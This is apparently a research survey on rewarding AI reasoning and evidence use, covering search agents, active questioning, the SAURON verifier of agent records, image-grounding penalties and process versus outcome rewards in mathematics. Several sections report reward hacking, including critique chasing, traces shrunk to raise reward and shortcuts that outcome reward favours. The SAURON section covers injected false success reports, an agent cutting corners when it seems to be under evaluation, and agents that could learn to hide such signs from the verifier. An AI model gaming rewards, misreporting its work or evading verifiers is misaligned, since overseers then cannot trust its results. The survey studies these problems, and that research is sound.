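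Liu and colleagues tried a simpler method than judging thoughts. It checks whether a retrieved passage contains the correct answer and whether the agent gave that answer. If the agent found the passage but answered wrongly, the method penalises the search less. If the agent answered correctly from memory when the evidence was available, the method gives the answer slightly less credit. No adjustment exceeds 10% of the original credit, so training still makes a correct answer from memory more likely, but by a smaller amount.

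The share of correct answers backed by a passage rose from 76.9% under Search-R1 to 93.4%, and accuracy rose by 4.6 points on the familiar sets and 6.1 on the unseen ones. These gains are larger than VERITAS's, though on a smaller model. The check is crude because a passage can contain the right name or date without supporting the answer, but it doesn't rely on a second model, which could make errors.

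### When asking and listening hold each other back

Some agents gather evidence by questioning people. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits this work into choosing what to ask (action selection) and revising one's view after the reply (belief tracking). In MediQ, one of the paper's tasks, the agent reads a short medical case, questions a patient played by another language model, and picks an answer from a fixed list.

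Suppose the agent asks what medicines the patient takes and learns that the patient has been on isoniazid for six months. If the agent doesn't revise its view and answers wrongly, outcome reward discourages the whole conversation, including the good question. If it asks something the patient can't answer, it gets no new information and so can't learn to revise its view better. While either skill is weak, improving the other brings little reward. Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking.

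They express it as two limits on how much one training step can improve an agent that is weak at both skills:

$$\text{gain in } I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \text{gain in } C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

(leaving out terms that become negligible for small steps). Here $I$ is how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, $C$ is how much the agent's own confidence in the truth rises during the conversation, $\eta$ is the step size, and the other symbols are positive constants. If $C$ is near zero, the questions can hardly improve. The proof assumes that poor belief tracking limits what the agent absorbs, so it shows what follows from that mechanism but isn't independent evidence for it.

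The experiments are better evidence. The researchers kept an agent's questions and the replies fixed but had a stronger reasoner update the beliefs. The quality of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward, which suggests that the agent's own belief tracking had been hiding the value of good questions.

They also replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown". Before training, this lowered accuracy by 10.75 points, from 41.25% to 30.5%. After training on outcome reward, it lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, from 61% to 55.5%. The agent had become much more accurate while depending less on what the patient told it, and it stuck to its first judgement more often. An agent that reads the opening description better needs the replies less, so a smaller loss isn't bad in itself. But the questions didn't become more informative during training, and an agent like this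 would probably do badly with patients whose replies overturn the first impression.

The remedy, AREW, labels individual steps. A question gets +1 if the reply contains new evidence and −1 if it doesn't. An update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rises and −1 if it falls. AREW then moves credit from the negative steps to the positive ones within the same conversation. If three questions get +1 and one gets −1, each of the three gains a third of a unit of credit and the other loses a whole unit (before scaling). The changes add up to zero, so the agent can't increase its total credit by asking extra questions that get +1.

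With one 7-billion-parameter model, AREW raised the MediQ score from 50.5 to 61.25 and the score on a hard troubleshooting task from 21.3 to 42.3. On a task of inferring a user's preferences from comparisons, labelling only the questions raised the score from 18.3 to 32.0, and labelling the updates as well raised it to 80.3. That fits the idea that each skill was limiting the other. With a different model, though, labelling only the questions raised the score from 11 to 73.

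In a customer-service test, ordinary training taught the agent to talk the simulated user through repairs and to use its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but the agent still struggled with those that required its own tools. AREW kept the agent using its tools and raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

Zou and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent directly for each positive label. On the preference task, this did nearly as well as AREW when the labels were accurate (73.7 against 80.3) but much worse when they flipped 20% of the labels at random (32.3 against 65.0). When they changed only negative labels to positive, the directly rewarded agent produced more steps with positive labels but still scored lower, a pattern they call critique chasing.

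The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful. AREW scored 40.0 with 10% of labels flipped and 65.0 with 20%, although more errors should lower the score. With half flipped, the labels carry no information, yet AREW still scored 30.3, against 18.3 for ordinary training. Results on this task evidently vary a lot between runs. The main tests also used new cases of the tasks the agents had trained on, so they are stronger evidence of better learning than of better behaviour when conditions change.

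### Checking evidence on long tasks

All these rewards depend on a trustworthy check, and checking gets harder when an agent takes dozens of actions. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, which grades such work against a list of criteria. In their example, a personal assistant updates a budget report and replies that it is done. SAURON finds that the report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases while the account data the agent retrieved gives $1,832.48, so the report fails the criterion that the two figures match.

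One part of SAURON searches the agent's actions and the final files and proposes claims, citing the exact place that should support each one. Another part retrieves the cited text and checks the claim against it. A program compares simple values, and a language model given only the claim and the cited text judges anything that needs interpretation. SAURON accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

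To test SAURON, the researchers edited records of real runs to insert 13 kinds of failure, such as a missing action or a false report of success, and paired each edited record with a clean one. SAURON detected 97% of the failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean records. The best rival, which was also given the full record of actions, detected 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. Having that record seems to matter more than checking each claim. In a separate test, SAURON's F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell by 0.15 without the record and by 0.03 without the claim checks.

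The researchers inserted failures with known signs, tested for exactly the behaviour they had changed, and left out records where the right verdict would have been ambiguous. For one kind of failure, they inserted a statement in which the agent admits cutting corners because it seems to be under evaluation. An agent trained against SAURON could learn not to write such a statement. Sanayei and colleagues say their test doesn't establish that SAURON can withstand agents trained to exploit it, and they leave its use as a training reward to future work.

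On TRAIL, a collection of errors that agents actually made, SAURON's F1 was 0.53 for general assistant tasks and 0.68 for software tasks. It identified both the location and the type of 44% of the errors in the general assistant tasks and 10% in the software tasks. TRAIL is also harder because it has 21 types of error and no final files to inspect, so realism alone may not explain the drop.

### Support, evidence gathering and truth

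Suppose someone asks an agent when a museum closes, and the agent answers "six" after reading that time in an old travel blog. The blog supports the answer, but the museum now closes at five. The agent should have checked the museum's own page, although that page could also be out of date.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, reward the search for evidence directly. They sample the model's answers with and without the retrieved text and pay for the change in the probability of the correct one:

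$$r = \log p(\text{correct} \mid \text{with text}) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid \text{without text})$$

A search that raises this probability from 20% to 80% earns a reward of about 1.39, and one that leaves it at 80% earns nothing. Rewarding any fall in uncertainty, though simpler, could reward an agent for becoming confident in a wrong answer. Average accuracy on the seven question sets rose from 29.9% to 34.6% with the best of the five weights tried for the probability-gain reward. A slightly higher weight gave only 30.4%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

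It is harder to judge whether an answer is supported when an agent reads several sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward for how well the sources jointly support an answer, with no term for factual accuracy. One risk is that the agent learns to present copies of the same story as independent confirmation, such as three news sites' reprints of one agency report.

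| Reward or check | Does the text support the claim? | Did the agent seek the right evidence? | Is the source true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | no | no | no |
| VERITAS | yes, by a model's judgement | no | no |
| Liu and colleagues | roughly: a passage contains the answer | yes | no |
| AREW | roughly: confidence moves towards the correct answer | yes | no |
| Hu and colleagues | roughly: the text makes the correct answer likelier | yes | no |
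| Cross-source reward | yes, across several sources | no, the documents are fixed | no |
| SAURON | yes, against the cited place | only if a criterion asks for it | no |

During training, the reference answers partly make up for the shortcomings in the last column, because an agent that relies on a false page usually answers wrongly and earns less reward. After training there are no reference answers. The unseen question sets in the VERITAS and Search-R1 experiments don't test this, since the agents searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia throughout. On the open web, finding a claim on a page may no longer be a good reason to believe it, which is the failure condition 4 describes. Rewarding faithfulness to the text could make this worse if the agent repeats a false claim it would otherwise have rejected from memory. Planting false passages among the search results and comparing agents trained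 with and without these rewards would directly test whether they do.

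## Image models trained to look at the right features

Argos and VERITAS score what a model writes. An older method instead targets how the model's output depends on its input. Researchers have used it on image models since at least 2017 and have often tested the resulting models under distribution shift. They also developed a control that later experiments often lack.

### Penalising the wrong pixels

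Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, started from the input gradient, which measures how much a model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A person marks the pixels that shouldn't matter, and training penalises sensitivity to them. This is supervised learning, so the aim is to minimise a loss, not to maximise a reward:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\log p_n(c_n) + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_n(k)$$

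Here $p_n(k)$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for image $n$, and $c_n$ is the correct class, so the first term is small when the model is confident in the right answers. The second term penalises the model for relying on irrelevant pixels. In this term, $g_{nd}$ is the model's sensitivity to pixel $d$, whose value is $x_{nd}$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term, which is standard, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. In the hammer example, the developer would mark the handles as irrelevant. Policy C couldn't avoid the penalty by describing the tool's shape, because the penalty doesn't depend on anything it writes.

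Ross and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their small network correctly classified 98% of the original training images and 96% of the test images. They then added a grey patch to a random corner of every image. In the training images, the patch's shade depended on the digit (180 for every 3, 80 for every 7), but in the test images it was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When they penalised sensitivity to the patches, test accuracy returned to roughly its original level.

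Using the patch made the model's answers more accurate in training, and the penalty overcame that advantage. A reward for good reasons would have to do the same for the skin lesions with ink marks.

A second experiment was closer to the choice between policies A and B. The network had to classify tiny coloured pictures, and two rules worked equally well, one about the corners and one about the top row. It learned the corner rule every time. When it was penalised for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. Marking 50 pictures (0.2% of the data) was enough, as long as every training batch included marked examples.

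Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data may contain the same misleading patch. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. If $\lambda_1$ is much higher, the network fails to learn the correct answers and does no better than guessing.

They also tried the method without human annotations. They trained a network, found the pixels it relied on most, and trained again with a penalty for relying on those pixels. On the decoy digits, one extra round restored the original accuracy. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks relies on the right features, but can do so after seeing the alternatives.

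The main decoy experiment compares training with correct marks to training with none. Ross and colleagues mention that penalising the gradient at every pixel can help a network generalise, so a penalty might help even if the marks are wrong. This probably doesn't explain a recovery of about 41 points on the decoy digits, but the possibility became a serious problem for work on photographs.

### Training on irrelevant regions

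In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. It can often guess from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut by changing the answer frequencies between training and test. "No" is more common than "yes" in training, but less common in the test.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained a network to be more sensitive to image regions that people's annotations marked as relevant. Both improved accuracy on the shifted test by eight points or more. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the improvement depended on the regions being relevant. They trained with inverted human relevance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted most, and with random scores. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted test.

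| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. The relevant and wrong-region versions also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 90% of them.

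Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, which means anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra objective made the network forget some of what it had learned about answer frequencies. With HINT, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9%, and test accuracy on a related dataset without the shift fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. Most of the improvement after the shift came from yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2%. On number questions, which depend heavily on looking at the picture, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%.

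To test this explanation, they replaced the regions with a crude penalty for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. With the penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9%.

The totals were similar, but the results differed by question type. SCR did better with random regions on yes/no questions, but on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, it scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. The human annotations may therefore have helped a little where guessing is hard, although the original network already scored 47.2% on these questions.

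Better accuracy after a distribution shift shows that better reasons caused the improvement only if training on irrelevant reasons doesn't produce the same improvement. Without that comparison, the first two rows of the table would have looked like strong support for the hypothesis, because a network trained to use better reasons did much better after a real shift. Replacing the relevant regions with irrelevant ones tests whether the content of the extra objective matters, while removing the objective, as in the Argos ablation, tests only whether having it matters.

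### Methods that pass the control

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduces a method that does better on this test. It trains a network to answer correctly when given only the relevant regions and to be uncertain when given only the irrelevant ones. It also penalises sensitivity to irrelevant regions and rewards agreement between the network's sensitivities and the human annotations. The table gives accuracy on three datasets after a shift in answer frequencies.

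| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| VisFIS, human annotations | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

The network did worse with random annotations than with ordinary training, so the content of the annotations mattered. Besides raising accuracy after the shift, VisFIS raised accuracy on familiar questions, from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI. But some of its benefit is possible without annotations. Training on pictures with random regions hidden raised accuracy after the shift to 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI, and the rest of the method added 4.7 points of VisFIS's 7.0-point gain.

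Ying and colleagues also asked whether measures of good reasons predict which models stay accurate after a shift. Across many CLEVR-XAI models, accuracy on familiar questions correlated at 0.863 with accuracy after the shift. Adding three measures of good reasons to the prediction gave 0.852, so they didn't help. The best VisFIS model, which was trained on human reasons, was more robust than the original network, but its sensitivities agreed less with the human annotations (a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29).

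The quality of the annotations matters too. These models receive a picture as a list of objects found by a detector, which often misses or misidentifies them. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, training the model to rely on that object when asked about the cow teaches it to use incorrect information. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their GQA training questions came with all the relevant information.

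They added the missing information to the training data and looked at test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The benefit of VisFIS after the shift rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points. The benefit was only 3.9 points when they chose the relevant objects by location alone, which also selected many irrelevant neighbours. More accurate annotations therefore gave a larger benefit, as one would expect if their content matters. The results on VQA-HAT, whose annotations are much less precise, were inconsistent.

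### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

*Evidence-RL* (2026) brings this approach to reinforcement learning for models like the one used in Argos. It hides part of the picture and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. For an answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$, the loss of support from hiding a region $\Omega$ is

$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi(y \mid I \text{ without } \Omega, q)$$

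where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the answer. To hide a region, the method replaces the model's internal representation of it with an average of its surroundings. It does this for the region that should contain the evidence and for three other regions of the same size, and computes a margin between −1 and 1:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\text{evidence}) - \text{mean}(s(\text{others}))}{\text{std}(s(\text{others})) + \epsilon}\right)$$

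where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A model that becomes less confident whenever anything is hidden gets no credit for that, because the other regions cancel it out. The reward is then

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

Suppose $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns about 1 if $m$ is 0.5, about 0.5 if $m$ is 0, and −0.04 if $m$ is −0.5. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if $m$ is 0.5, so it can earn more than a correct answer that depends on the wrong region. Argos's gate prevents this, and so does a similar reward sketched in *VisualFLIP* (2026), which only adjusts rewards among equally correct answers.

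Like the gradient penalty, this reward measures what the answer depends on rather than relying on the trace. However, the evidence region is a box around an object, taken from existing annotations. Hiding a whole hammer hides its red handle as well as its shape, so policies A and B would both lose support and earn the reward. The method can detect a model that ignores the object, but not one that relies on the wrong feature of it.

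In its most useful comparison, *Evidence-RL* trains the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the same data with and without the evidence term. The table gives scores on five of the nine tests and the average over all nine.

| Test | Before training | Correctness reward only | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting) | 80.8 | 89.9 | 93.9 |
| VLMsAreBlind (simple perception) | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
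| HallusionBench (illusions and invented details) | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
| FREAK (pictures that defy expectations) | 10.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 62.5 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

The model trained with the evidence reward scores 12.6 points higher on average than the model trained only on correctness. More than a third of that lead comes from MMMU, where the correctness-only model lost 30 points. Such a large drop suggests that its training damaged more than its use of images. On VLMsAreBlind, the evidence reward made almost no difference.

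The nine tests share no images with the training data, so they show that the improvement carries over to new material, but none of this directly tests a distribution shift that breaks a shortcut. FREAK comes closest to such a shift, since its pictures include a pair of glasses with one arm and a rickshaw with three tyres. A model that answers from how these objects usually look will get them wrong. The evidence reward raised the FREAK score by 4.4 points, but the model still failed more than three quarters of the test.

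The experiment also lacks an irrelevant-region control. The researchers replaced the evidence boxes with random ones to check the measurement, and the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. But they don't report training a model with random boxes, so the experiment can't rule out the problem that Shrestha and colleagues found.

The researchers also trained a version that applied the margin to the whole reasoning trace. It earned more reward during training, but its traces on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 49.3 for the main version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds" before its answer. They explain that the reward is averaged over the trace, so the model can raise it by leaving out words that don't depend on the picture. Argos's average over cited points has a similar weakness.

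Relying on the image can also be a mistake. One test question, about the mass of a cement truck, came with a blank image. The original model chose the sensible option, while the trained one replied that it couldn't tell from the image.

### Random masks and blank images

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, ran the irrelevant-region control in reinforcement learning. They trained Molmo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on physics problems. In one version, they also rewarded the model for directing its attention (the weights that set how much it draws on each part of its input) to the non-white parts of the picture. Average accuracy on three sets of problems was 10.7% without this reward and 11.5% with it. When they rewarded attention to randomly chosen regions instead, average accuracy was between 11.4% and 12.1%.

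The choice of region therefore made no clear difference, though there was little improvement to explain. Non-white pixels are also a poor stand-in for relevant evidence, since they include every label and arrow. In a further control, adding random noise to the attention measurements lowered accuracy to 6.6% or less. An uninformative reward can be harmful, so it makes sense to compare a method with ordinary training as well as with its random version.

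*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a more drastic control, replacing every training image with a blank grey one and then testing the model on real images. On geometry problems, reinforcement learning with real images improved a 3-billion-parameter model by 23.8 points, and training with grey images improved it by 12.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, grey images gave 78% of the improvement that real images did. Much of the apparent improvement in visual reasoning therefore didn't require seeing the training images.

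They then built a task that can't be solved without looking at the picture. Each picture shows labelled points on a grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The pictures come in pairs, and in some pairs the lowest point moves, for instance from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the same question has a different answer. The reward depended only on the answer and its format. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on pictures with 8 or 12 points raised its accuracy on new pictures with 20 points from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a shorter comparison, training on grey images produced essentially no improvement.

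*Evidence-RL* proves that a reward based only on the text can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that doesn't if both give the same answers. This is the tie in condition 1. Ye and colleagues broke the tie by changing the questions, much as adding blue-handled hammers to the training images would make outcome reward favour policy B. When they added captions from which the model could read the answer, it earned almost full reward in training, but its improvement on the 20-point pictures fell from 32.3 to 12.0 points.

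Training only on these constructed pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture with one third constructed pictures avoided this loss and kept over 80% of the improvement on the 20-point pictures. Ye and colleagues generated every picture, so they could guarantee that the model had to look at them to answer. For photographs, a developer would first have to find out which questions the model can answer without seeing the photograph.

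## Mathematics: grading steps against grading final answers

A marker can grade each line of a mathematical solution as well as its answer, so mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison of process and outcome rewards. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made an early and thorough comparison using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems a model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of its correct answers whose reasoning traces contain at least one step that human annotators judged wrong.

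In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the correct answer, 12. An outcome reward gives this solution full credit because it checks only the final answer.

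### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two main ways. In outcome training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the correct answer, over several rounds. In process training, it imitated solutions that people had written.

They also built reward models, which score solutions. One kind learned from outcome labels, which show whether a solution ended in the right answer. The other learned from step labels, which show whether the steps so far were correct and which annotators supplied for 1,560 solutions. Some systems used a reward model only at test time, to choose among 96 solutions. Others also used one during training, to pick the solutions that the solution-writing model learned to imitate. Systems without a reward model gave the most common of their 96 answers. All figures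 are percentages.

| Training | Role of the reward model | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | none | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Process | none | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome | chooses at test time (outcome labels) | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Process | chooses at test time (outcome labels) | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Process | chooses at test time (step labels) | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| No human solutions | trains and chooses (outcome labels) | 13.8 | 5.5 |
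| Process first | trains and chooses (outcome labels) | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Process first | trains and chooses (step labels) | 12.9 | 3.8 |

In the first two rows, final-answer error is nearly the same, but trace error is much higher after outcome training. Even when a reward model selected among its solutions, the outcome-trained model had a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on step scores.

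The sixth row is surprising because that model was trained with almost no human solutions and no step labels, yet its trace error was only 5.5%. Its reward model was trained on outcome labels, but the reward model's scores agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time and with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to check steps because recognising a sensible step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where flawed steps rarely lead to correct answers.

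The trace error rates are rough estimates, because annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's rate of 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and rises to 22.8% if it counts when either did.

The researchers also tested six of their systems on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Final-answer error ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%, with no clear trend by type of training. The outcome-trained model from the first row got 65.7% of the problems wrong and the process-trained model from the second row got 67.6% wrong, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

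This is close to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. Two models answered familiar problems about equally well, and the one that reasoned better did no better than the other on unfamiliar problems. But the unfamiliar problems were simply harder, and the researchers had not designed them to make a particular shortcut fail. The six systems also didn't include the one trained on step scores.

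Sounder reasoning did help when a system could decline to answer. When the process-trained model skipped the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. Skipping problems in the same way reduced the outcome-trained model's error about threefold. A possible reason for the difference is that a reward model can use mistakes in the steps as a sign of a wrong answer only if solutions with correct answers don't contain similar mistakes.

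### A better judge of solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with the harder MATH problems and far more labels. Human labellers marked each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. Neutral covered ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

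Most of these solutions had a wrong answer but a high score from the latest process reward model. Each of those must contain a mistake the reward model had missed, so labelling them is more informative than labelling obvious failures.

The trained process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.2 give 0.19, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. Longer solutions also score lower when their steps are equally likely to be correct. Four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, while twenty give 0.36.

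To test the process reward model, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had the model choose one per problem. The chosen solution had the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. To avoid paying for more human labelling, they used their large process reward model to label the solutions. Step labels again gave the best results. When each solution got a single label, labels from the large reward model worked better than labels from checking the final answer, because an answer check marks flawed solutions as correct if they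 happen to reach the right answer.

The evidence on distribution shift comes from the AMC mathematics competitions and recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for university credit. The exams appeared after the models' training data was collected. For each question, the reward models chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Most common answer |
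|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model was 5.8 points on MATH and 9.1 points here (about 21 questions). The outcome reward model did better than taking the most common answer on MATH, but worse on all three AP exams. One would expect this if it had learned signs of a correct answer that were less reliable in other subjects.

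However, this is evidence about the reward model that judges solutions, not about the behaviour of the model that produces them. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the solver by reinforcement, so the reward model only ranked solutions from a solver that hadn't been trained to score well on it. They also call the shift modest, and their small experiment with matched data didn't include the exams. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites less encouraging later findings that process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models asked to criticise each step.

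### The case that outcome reward is enough

DeepSeek decided against using process reward models when it developed R1. It found that learned reward models invite reward hacking in large-scale training and take substantial resources to retrain, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts another reason, that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one is correct. R1 succeeded with rewards for final answers alone, which raised the question of why a reward that ignores the reasoning should improve it.

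Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a short proof. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's responses to a question contain sound reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and flawed reasoning reaches it with probability $\beta$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward in a large group is

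$$\mu = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta$$

With $\sigma$ for the spread of the rewards, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely even though no one has looked at the reasoning.

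For example, suppose a model writes 100 responses, of which 40 reason soundly and 60 contain mistakes. Of the 40 sound responses, 36 are marked correct (perhaps the answer check rejects the format of the other four). Of the 60 flawed ones, 18 are also marked correct. Then $\mu$ is 0.54 and $\sigma$ is about 0.50. The average advantage is (0.9 − 0.54)/0.50, or +0.72, for sound reasoning and (0.3 − 0.54)/0.50, or −0.48, for flawed reasoning.

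These averages can hide a shortcut, because each of the 18 lucky responses still has a positive advantage of 0.92. Suppose 15 of them used one shortcut that always works on the training questions, and the other three were correct by accident. The table splits the flawed responses accordingly.

| Reasoning | Responses | Correct answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 36 | +0.72 |
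| Flawed, all | 60 | 18 | −0.48 |
| Flawed: the shortcut | 15 | 15 | +0.92 |
| Flawed: other mistakes | 45 | 3 | −0.95 |

The theorem's premise holds, and training at first favours sound reasoning over flawed reasoning on average. But it favours the shortcut even more. As the other mistakes become rare, the remaining flawed responses mostly use the shortcut, so $\beta$ rises towards 1 and overtakes $\alpha$, after which training favours flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to widen during training, which is likely when the mistakes are varied but not when one of them reliably gives the correct answer. If sound reasoning were right every time, the shortcut would tie with it, as policy A tied with policy B in the hammer example.

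Assuming that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ is therefore close to assuming that condition 1 is false. The assumption is plausible for mathematics problems with a numerical answer, because a confused solution will rarely reach the right number by accident. It is less safe when a model can remember the answer or infer it from a quirk in how the questions were written, and it can be false, as with the ink marks on skin lesions.

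Wen and colleagues tested their explanation by counting an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its untrained version at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024. When only the answer counts, an untrained model given enough attempts often solves as many problems as the trained version, which had led some researchers to conclude that outcome-reward training adds no new ability. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. Outcome reward seems to have improved the reasoning in this case, though the experiment doesn't show whether a process reward would have improved it more.

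Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, defend outcome feedback on different grounds, by asking how much data each kind of feedback needs. They assume that a solution's total reward is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. Given many solutions and their totals, one can look for the step rewards that best fit those totals and use them to predict how well a new policy will do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of that prediction is at most about

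$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of solutions and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. Apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$, totals are then as informative as step-by-step feedback.

The important assumption is coverage, which $C$ measures. $C$ compares how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation with how often the data contains that step there. If a step occurs in 20% of the new policy's solutions and in 2% of the data, $C$ is at least 10, and the same accuracy requires ten times as much data. If the step never occurs in the data, there is no guarantee.

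Coverage is easiest when many routes lead to the same situation, as in a board game, because they all supply data about it. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the situation is the whole text so far, so different routes never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions. If each of 20 choices is twice as likely under a new policy as in the data, the ratio for the whole solution is 2 to the power of 20, or about a million. The theorem still holds, but the bound is then too weak to be very useful.

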